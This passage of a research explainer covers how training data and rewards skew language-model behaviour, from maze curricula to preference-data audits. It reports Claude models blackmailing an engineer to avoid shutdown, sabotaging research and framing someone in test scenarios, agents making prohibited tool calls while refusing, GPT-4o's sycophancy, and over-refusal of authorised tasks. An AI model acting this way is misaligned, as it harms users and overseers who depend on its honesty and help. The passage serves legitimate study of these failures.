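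In Cheese in the Corner, both methods produced policies that pursued the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. Some versions worked with even smaller shares. The strongest version combined ACCEL with exact regret values, which a separate algorithm calculated by solving each maze. It worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The methods improved on ordinary training because the adversary usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

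Both methods are limited by the levels they can reach. Prioritised replay can only store levels that it has sampled, so it becomes less effective as distinguishing levels become rarer. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits create distinguishing levels, ACCEL worked even if the original mix contained none. When tested with the cheese in every possible position in one maze, some trained policies missed it in a few positions.

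With the repair, a training run in the two cheese worlds took about 80 minutes instead of 40, because the program had to play extra levels to estimate regret.

### When regret estimates fail

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return, which developers don't know for most real tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a practical estimate that subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return the program has ever recorded there. This estimate depends on the program having done well in the level at least once.

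In Keys and Chests, that dependence caused the repair to fail. Suppose a policy wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one of the three chests in a level. If we ignore the small discount for later rewards, its true regret is 2. But its highest recorded return and current return are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary discards the level. A policy rarely opens all three chests in a maze by luck, but high returns are easier to get in levels with ten chests. The estimates are therefore higher in those levels, and the adversary favours them even though collecting keys is a good habit there.

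In this world, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its ability to edit levels hurt it, because biased estimates could mislead ACCEL more than they could mislead prioritised replay. They propose using a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, or using the predictions of a value estimate.

The repair also assumes that developers can build distinguishing situations and train the system in them. That is realistic for a simulated robot, but less so for a chatbot whose unusual situations involve real people and organisations. If no distinguishing situations are available before the system is used, the method has nothing to select.

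The approach also depends on the reward being reliable in situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those situations. The problem could be serious for chatbots. A reward model's scores tend to be least accurate for rare cases, and if it overrates a strange answer, that answer raises the best score recorded for the prompt. This raises the estimated regret, so the adversary would select that prompt and train the policy towards the overrated answer.

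*CoinRun* (2023) describes a policy called ACE that first trained in levels with the coin at the end, then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. According to the report, it generalised to the correct goal. This method still requires access to those changed levels before the policy goes into use.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour with tools

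A language model can have a similar gap between training and use. Developers increasingly deploy language models as *agents*, which act through *tool calls*, commands to other software such as an email program or a database. In a conversation, a model can usually avoid harm by declining to answer, but an agent may reach a point halfway through a task where the easiest way to finish it would harm someone. If safety training includes only conversations, it contains no examples of how to act in that situation.

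In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report such a gap in the company's Claude models. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly in chat. But when the model acted as an agent in fictional scenarios, it sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

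The researchers concluded that such behaviour came largely from gaps in safety training, though they also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, in the safety examples or elsewhere. They concluded that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. For example, it might treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continue as the AI in such stories often does. This explanation fits a result from a sabotage scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name.

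The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour in these scenarios improved during further reinforcement learning. However, that training used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so the improvement doesn't rule out a side effect of training on other tasks, such as programming. Their own explanation also differs from the one for CoinRun, where the policy had learned a specific proxy that earned full reward. They instead blame habits from before the reward training.

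Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of more varied safety training by comparing sets of reinforcement learning tasks. The original tasks were mostly harmful requests with a short system prompt or none. The varied set kept the same requests but added tool descriptions and longer, more diverse system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still differed considerably from the agent scenarios. When the varied tasks were mixed with the original ones, the model's behaviour in those scenarios improved faster, by a "small but significant" amount. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

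### Refusals that do not carry over to actions

Several research groups have since compared how language models behave in conversation and with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts in both settings, so differences in the requests can't explain the results. Models that refused in text broke the rules substantially more often when they had tools, and some made a prohibited tool call while writing a refusal. The study suggests that tools give a model more ways to act and strengthen the pressure to complete the task.

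*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap in five models, using 2,304 prompts. In some cases, models carried out as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat when they could act through a tool call. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safely it chose actions.

The researchers also examined the signal inside each network that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model selected an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. In four models, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the tool call altogether instead of making it safe. A weak tendency to refuse therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

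More refusal would also stop agents from doing some tasks they have permission to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where how risky the task looks varies separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. The tests can therefore distinguish a model that checks permission from one that judges it by appearances. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Among 17 combinations of models and supporting software, those that scored high on safety often did poorly at completing authorised tasks. Safety training that adds only harmful agent tasks could make this problem worse, just as training on harmful prompts alone makes chatbots refuse harmless ones.

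### When training in conversation is enough

Some training in conversation improves behaviour with tools. Kutasov and colleagues tried several training sets on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three agent scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Training first used about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test scenarios, each showing the AI behaving well. This lowered the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. When the example responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. The effect therefore depended heavily on how the responses were written, not only on whether the examples covered the right kind of situation.

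The researchers got about the same result with a set of ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, without using tools or acting on its own. This set had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the set of agent scenarios. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written description of its values. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, close to where it had started.

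The model trained on advice also did better than those trained on the agent scenarios in a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore stop misconduct in the test but leave similar misconduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

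*SIGMA* (2026) supports the finding that conversations can be enough. The models were trained only on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas, yet they became safer in agent tasks with many steps, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. The full method combined a reward based on a written specification of the model's intended behaviour with one based on a scoring rubric. With the specification reward alone, however, the model did more harm on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, than before training. With the rubric reward alone, it did less harm on that test but did not improve on the kind of scenario in which Claude had resorted to blackmail.

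What a model learns from its safety examples also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, between pretraining and safety training. Two models with identical safety training could then learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. As with the yellow gem and the red line, the examples fitted more than one interpretation and did not determine which one the model learned.

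Developers can use this to fill gaps in coverage. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's values and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which dealt with the test scenarios. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that the approach worked inconsistently for behaviour that the researchers could not demonstrate directly, and that small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override its effect. These experiments used Gemma and GLM models rather than Claude, mostly in one simple setting and with a single training run for most conditions. Even so, a large training run will probably contain some conflicting examples, and developers have few chances to notice in rare situations that a model has lost the intended values.

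## How choices made during training skew the data that follow

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces many of its own training examples, which researchers call *on-policy data*. What it has learned so far therefore affects which behaviours it tries next. If bad luck gives a behaviour low reward the first few times, the policy tries it less often and may never produce the examples that would correct the error. Behaviour that earns reward becomes more common in the policy's output, and developers may then train later models on that output.

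### The hot stove effect

In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described how learners come to underrate what they avoid. They called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

The smallest example has one behaviour, which gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. The learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was +1.

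| Rewards | Chance | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then no second try | 50% | −1 |
| +1, then −1 | 25% | 0 |
| +1, then +1 | 25% | +1 |

The average estimate is −0.25 because an unlucky start stays uncorrected, while after a lucky start the second try moves the estimate back towards the truth, from 1 to 0.5 on average.

The rewards themselves are unbiased, since a thousand such learners would make about 1,500 tries and all their rewards together would average zero. The bias appears because each learner averages only its own rewards, and the lowest averages come from the learners with the fewest tries.

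In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that the effect is general. Their learner chooses among several options for a fixed number of rounds and meets two conditions. First, all else equal, a higher average reward for an option never makes the learner less likely to choose it. Second, when the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's past rewards don't influence which of the others it picks. Then the average reward the learner observes for each option, including the best one, is in expectation at or below the option's true value. The two are equal only if an option's own rewards don't influence how often the learner tries it.

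In simulations with two options whose true values were 1.0 and 0.75, a learner that always picked the option with the higher average so far underestimated the values by 0.29 on average after 8 rounds. After 1,000 rounds the error was still about 0.2, because in many runs the learner never went back to an option it had dropped. A learner that picked at random 10% of the time had almost as large an error after 8 rounds (0.25), but practically none in long runs. The theorem applies to the average over many runs, so some estimates in a single run can still be too high. With five options and 100 rounds, the learner that never picked at random underestimated at least three of them in about two thirds of runs, but all five in only 8%.

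A language model usually makes a behaviour less frequent rather than dropping it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that this is enough to cause the bias. In the paper's example, the true value is again 0, and rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the behaviour twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, ten further tries shrink an early average of +1 to about 0.17, while one further try raises an early average of −1 to −0.67. The final estimates average −0.141, and 59% of them are below zero. If the learner made no further tries after a bad start, the average would be −0.235.

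Denrell proves that the final average is too low for any distribution of rewards, as long as a better start always leads to more tries. If poor results lead to more tries instead, the average is too high. In his example the bias is proportional to the spread of the rewards, so it is largest for behaviours whose rewards vary most.

Allowing for small samples removes only part of the problem. Denrell considers learners that use Bayes' rule and start from accurate expectations about how good behaviours usually are. Their estimates are right on average, but more than half of the learners end up with estimates below the average true value, while a minority end up well above it. For all these learners, the bias fades as they try a behaviour more often, so it matters most for behaviours that stay rare.

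### Why the selected behaviour looks too good

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that the result of Nie and colleagues could mislead people who use such data. That result holds when the option and the number of rounds are fixed in advance. In practice, people often stop an experiment when the results look good and then estimate the value of the option that did best. Shin and colleagues prove that each of these habits, taken alone, biases estimates upwards.

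For an option named in advance, they derive a formula that covers both early stopping and uneven sampling:

average error = −Cov(estimate, number of tries) / average number of tries

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high estimates tend to go with many tries. In the example with one behaviour, the covariance is 0.375 and the average number of tries is 1.5, so the error is −0.25. Stopping after a success reverses the sign of the error, because the highest estimates then come from the fewest tries. If a behaviour succeeds half the time and the learner tries it until the first success, the estimated success rate averages 0.69.

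Choosing the behaviour with the higher estimate also introduces an upward bias in that estimate, which can outweigh the hot stove effect. Suppose a learner examines two behaviours in the way described above, each with a true value of 0, and keeps the one with the higher estimate. Each estimate is 0.25 too low on average, but the estimate of the behaviour it keeps averages +0.19, and the estimate of the one it rejects averages −0.69. The data will therefore probably understate the value of a behaviour that training abandoned after poor results and overstate the value of the one it selected. Many abandoned behaviours really are bad, but the estimate alone doesn't show which.

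A method that combines uneven sampling, early stopping and selection can overestimate or underestimate an option's value overall. Shin and colleagues studied one such method, lil'UCB, which searches for the best option while allowing for the chance that rarely tried options are better than their results so far suggest. They show that its estimate for the option it reports is always too high on average.

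Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates, because a learner keeps trying what it rates highly. However, correcting them requires new rewards from the task or from people. A reward model that no longer changes gives an overrated answer the same inflated score each time, so more tries don't help.

### Answers a language model stops giving

These theorems concern learners that keep a separate average for each option and don't carry over directly to language models. The basic training step, called a policy-gradient update, acts directly only on answers the policy has sampled. The probabilities of other answers still change, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the answers share parameters. The reward may also involve no randomness. If a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, a good solution can't get a low reward by chance, but it can become so rare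 that training no longer reinforces it.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often training misses a rare solution. They studied GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the group. Otherwise the algorithm updates the policy, even if no answer in the group used the rare solution. With N answers in the group, the chance of such an update is

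(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

where μ is the share of the policy's answers that are correct and τ is the share that use the rare correct solution. Suppose half of the answers are correct and 2% use the rare solution.

| Answers per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Groups of intermediate size are the riskiest, because very small groups often cause no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Plyusov and colleagues describe eight as a commonly used size. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that an update from an intermediate-sized group can raise the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of the correct answers the group missed.

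They also trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with groups of different sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests, for a single attempt and for 256 attempts.

| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Training with groups of 8 more than tripled the model's success rate on one attempt, but the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. Correct solutions that had been rare before training also lost more probability with groups of 8 than with groups of 2 or 32. The pattern fits the formula, although Plyusov and colleagues say the theory can't predict which group size will be worst for a real model.

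Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one correct route each, and success over many attempts still declined, so missed alternative solutions to the same problem can't be the whole explanation. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which is that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. They trained language models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked correct solutions that the original model had written. As the models learned to solve some problems, they became less likely to produce these solutions to other problems. Problems that the original model seldom solved were at a particular disadvantage, because training can't reinforce correct answers that the model never samples. Success on one attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps success over 256 attempts was below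 that of the original model.

It is still unclear how general this narrowing is. Plyusov and colleagues cite other research in which longer or more carefully scaled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Language models can also abandon a whole type of behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a scoring rule that some developers use to discourage models from making up facts. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer incurs a penalty, and declining to answer earns 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 80%.

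Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 4 for a wrong one, and it would get 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. On average, it gains 0.75 points by answering an easy question and loses 3 by answering a hard one. If both kinds are equally common, answering everything loses an average of 1.125 points per question. If the model first adjusts its general tendency to answer, it will learn to decline the easy questions as well.

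Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, and had it use the first word of each response to choose whether to answer or decline. On 500 separate easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to decline the easy ones.

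Once the model had stopped answering, training had almost no way to correct it. Declining always earned 0, so the sampled responses gave no evidence that answering easy questions would earn more, and by the end of the runs the measured push from the reward was exactly zero. The KL penalty didn't help either. If p is the probability of answering, both the expected push from the reward and the pull of the penalty contain the factor p × (1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost never answers. The exponential tilt describes the policy that training would ideally reach, but training can stall long before then.

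In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000, ending with an average probability of answering of 65%. The study covers one family of models and short factual questions, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. With fewer hard questions or a smaller penalty, the collapse might not occur. The low rating persisted for the same reason as in the hot stove effect, although it didn't begin with bad luck.

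### How a habit spread through OpenAI's models

Reward can also make a harmless habit grow from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

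Most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure shows how consistently the reward favoured these words, but not by how much. Creature words had apparently become a proxy for playfulness.

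Training used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those responses, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, and the reward did not penalise creature words elsewhere.

Reusing the model's output probably reinforced the habit. Developers often fine-tune new models on examples written by earlier models. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common in a model's answers, and some of those answers become fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be the same kind of habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

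The KL penalty can fail to stop such a loop because in each generation it measures only the distance from that generation's starting point, which already includes the earlier increases. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers contain a certain word, and reward training multiplies the odds of the word by 2.7, as happens when answers with the word score just 0.1 points higher and β = 0.1. The share rises to 0.27%, which few people would notice. If the next model learns from these answers and then goes through the same reward training, its share rises to about 0.7%, and a third model's reaches 2%.

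OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still overused them because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added a standing instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

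This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't distinguish between the two ways the habit could have spread. The fine-tuning data contained creature words, so recycling is a plausible cause of GPT-5.5's behaviour. Measuring how much recycling contributed would have required training a comparable model without those examples, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

### When users choose what to rate

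People's choices can also skew the data. Paid labellers judge the answers a developer gives them, but chatbot users rate an answer only if they feel like it. So the collected ratings can misrepresent what users think, even if every rating is sincere.

In an invented example, 1,000 users see a flattering answer, 1,000 see a candid one, and 600 in each group are satisfied. Flattery makes satisfied users more likely to rate the answer, so 10% of them give a thumbs-up, compared with 5% of satisfied users in the candid group. In both groups, 5% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down.

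| | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 60 | 30 |
| Thumbs-down ratings | 20 | 20 |
| Positive share of ratings | 75% | 60% |

A reward based on these ratings would favour flattery, even though users are equally satisfied with both answers. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

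In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company believed that adding a reward signal based on these ratings, together with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

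OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the evidence doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company suspected that changes that had each looked beneficial alone did harm together. OpenAI also doesn't say which answers users chose to rate. Uneven rating, as in the invented example, could have contributed, but users may simply have liked being agreed with.

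The timing of ratings could be another cause, because users usually rate an answer straight away, before finding out whether the advice was any good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The final test before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results.

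## Detecting skewed coverage and its effects

A test that uses the same kind of data as training can have the same skew, as may have happened with OpenAI's last check on the GPT-4o update. Other tests avoid this problem. The easiest to run need only the preference data, several examine a finished reward model, and the most informative one requires retraining the reward model on a different mix of the same examples.

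### Counting encounters before training

The simplest audit is to count the pairs in a table with a row for each behaviour type and a column for each kind of situation. In the earlier invented example, where a crude reward model learned to favour agreement, this table would show 90 pairs with a true claim and 10 with a false one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which traces sycophancy to preference data, sorts 41,787 examples of users making claims, drawn from three datasets, by how valid the claims were and how open the user was. The validity of the claims differed substantially between datasets. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, had the largest share of users with low openness. If agreement wins more often in one dataset than in another, the reason may therefore be that its users were right more often, rather than that its labellers had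 different tastes.

A second count compares how often a feature appears only in the preferred answer with how often it appears only in the rejected one. A reader did this for HH-RLHF in a comment on the online post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The text "https://" appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940, so answers with a link won 17% of these comparisons. If the answers were otherwise equal, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score for a link would be −1.55. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230, which gives −0.33. The post had found that a reward model trained on this dataset gave lower scores to both, and that it scored answers with fake links below an unrelated fact about Paris.

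These counts don't explain why answers with links lost. Annotators may have rejected them because the chatbot had made up the links, and searching for "https://" can't distinguish an invented link from a working one. If nearly all the links in the data were invented, every label could be right and the reward model would still wrongly learn to penalize links in general. The pattern is also easy to overlook, since under 1% of the roughly 160,000 pairs had a link in only one of the two answers.

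Preferences vary between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for auditing preference data, measures how strongly the labels favour a trait. A positive score means that responses with more of the trait tend to be preferred. Verbosity scored 0.34 in a dataset called MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data. Politeness scored about 0.15 in the first two but only 0.01 in the arena data. Developers who combine datasets like these therefore also choose, perhaps without noticing, how strongly the combined data favours politeness.

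### Finding features nobody has named

A developer can count only the features that someone has thought of, but *sparse autoencoders* can suggest others. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to convert its input into a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and then rebuild the input from that list. The limit on active features encourages each one to represent a single recognisable property.

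In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's vector from the other's in each pair. For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder with 32 features on these differences. On average, about four features were active per pair.

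A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what distinguished the answers. To check the description, a second model used it to label 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these labels correlated with its actual values. Finally, they estimated how each feature related to people's choices:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(a + b × feature + c × length difference)

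Here b measures the feature's relationship with the label when length is held constant. The earlier steps don't use the labels, so a developer can look for gaps before paying anyone to label the data. Those steps identify what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the ways paired answers differ. The last step identifies *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer won.

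Two of the datasets show how much the source of the answers matters. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset from the study of 15,000 people in five countries, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which took answers from 21 language models, paired answers often differed in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the answers under instructions to express diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice.

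The method also found that, in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain this, because most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was generally irrelevant to the prompts. Annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. The researchers raise this risk but didn't test whether it happens.

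The 32 features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. In a sample of pairs where annotators explained their choices, 60% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These relationships are only correlations. The researchers also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because the vectors are unlikely to represent correctness.

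Rare behaviour is especially hard to detect with this method. With only 32 features, a behaviour found in one pair in a thousand probably won't get its own. The features may also depend on details of the method. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, rebuilt the autoencoders and had difficulty reproducing the reported features, whichever model they used to produce the vectors. Many of the features they found were near duplicates.

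### Accuracy on each type of case

After training, developers usually check how often the reward model picks the preferred answer in new pairs. Suppose a test set contains 980 common cases and 20 rare ones. A reward model that gets 95% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones right has 931 + 8 = 939 correct answers, an overall accuracy of 93.9%. If it got every rare case wrong, its overall accuracy would be 93.1%, and if it got every one right, 95.1%, a difference of only two percentage points.

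Reporting accuracy separately for common and rare cases reveals the problem, but 20 rare cases are too few to measure it well. Eight correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 20% and 60%. With 80 correct out of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. Developers therefore need to collect far more rare cases for the test set than a random sample would provide.

Movva and colleagues report that in the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because users preferred an answer with toxic content. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. A model that only lacked relevant training examples would probably have scored near 25%, so a score this low means that the model had learned a preference opposed to the one the test measures.

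Even separate results can mislead if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, because a proxy feature that works on the training pairs will also work on the test pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups of users, or all the answers from certain chatbots, for testing.

### Changing one feature and comparing scores

Poor accuracy on a category doesn't show which feature caused it. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a suspected feature doesn't isolate its effect, because those answers usually differ in other ways too. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this by having GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF answers for 19 features and estimating how much each contributed to the score. They compared two reward models, an earlier one trained without HH-RLHF and a later one trained with it. With the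 other labelled features held equal, the earlier model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the later model scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

Comparing the two models helps separate the dataset's effect from what the reward model had already learned, but it can't account for features that nobody labelled. OpenAI's audit of creature words had a similar limit, because answers to the same task with and without "goblin" can also differ in other ways.

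A more direct test changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone, as in the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. A language model can do the rewriting, but it often makes other changes as well, such as correcting spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting every answer twice to cancel these side effects. For an answer that has the feature,

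effect = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

RATE rewrites each answer twice. If the answer has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and the feature should be the main remaining difference between them. For an answer that starts without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so RATE subtracts their scores in the opposite order. It then averages the differences over many answers.

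To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect a film review's score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to reviews that did, so that the two features were correlated. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again but left the spelling correct, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, therefore gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the experiment, estimates from a single rewrite and from simple averages moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice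 cost roughly $60.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions:

- The rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature.
- Those changes add to or subtract from the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

The first assumption could easily fail for flattery. If the rewriter lengthens answers when it adds flattery and shortens them when it removes flattery, RATE counts the effect of length as part of the effect of flattery.

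For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias towards long answers may come mainly from poor measurement. They also found that OffsetBias, the corrected version of FsfairX, improved less on length than simple averages suggested, and that the correction may have made it penalise complexity.

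An average effect can also conceal skew. If lists raise a recipe's score by one point and lower a condolence letter's by one point, the average effect over equal numbers of both is zero, so developers should calculate the effect separately for each situation. RATE measures only how features affect the reward model's scores. To decide whether those effects are wrong, developers have to compare the scores with human judgments of the same pairs. RATE also can't determine what caused the effects, or how a policy trained on the scores will behave.

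### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can look for thin coverage without first choosing a feature to check by training several reward models and comparing their scores for the same answers. When a behaviour's score rests on only 20 comparisons, as in the earlier example, it can vary widely by chance. Reward models trained on different samples would therefore give that behaviour widely different scores, but would give similar scores to a behaviour with thousands of comparisons. A wide spread suggests that the data aren't sufficient to score the behaviour reliably.

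If all the models train on the same 20 comparisons, they may not disagree enough to reveal a problem, because an unrepresentative sample biases them all in the same way. More data from a skewed source doesn't help. Crude reward models trained mostly on true claims would all favour agreement equally, so their unanimity would look reassuring.

Shared pretraining has a similar effect where preference data are scarce. Christian and colleagues found that models inherited values from their base models, so comparing only models built on Llama would probably not reveal what they had all taken from it. A useful comparison needs different base models as well as different data.

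Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found signs of a shared bias in seven open reward models. The study converted the models' scores for possible answers to opinion surveys into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. On questions from PRISM, the models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. But on the American survey, the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

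The seven models weren't independent, since three came from the same developer, OpenAssistant. The ranking they shared may also come partly from how the match between models and groups was measured. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its probabilities are nearly even, and any group whose opinions are evenly divided will seem to match it. Either way, comparing these models only with each other would not have revealed what they had in common.

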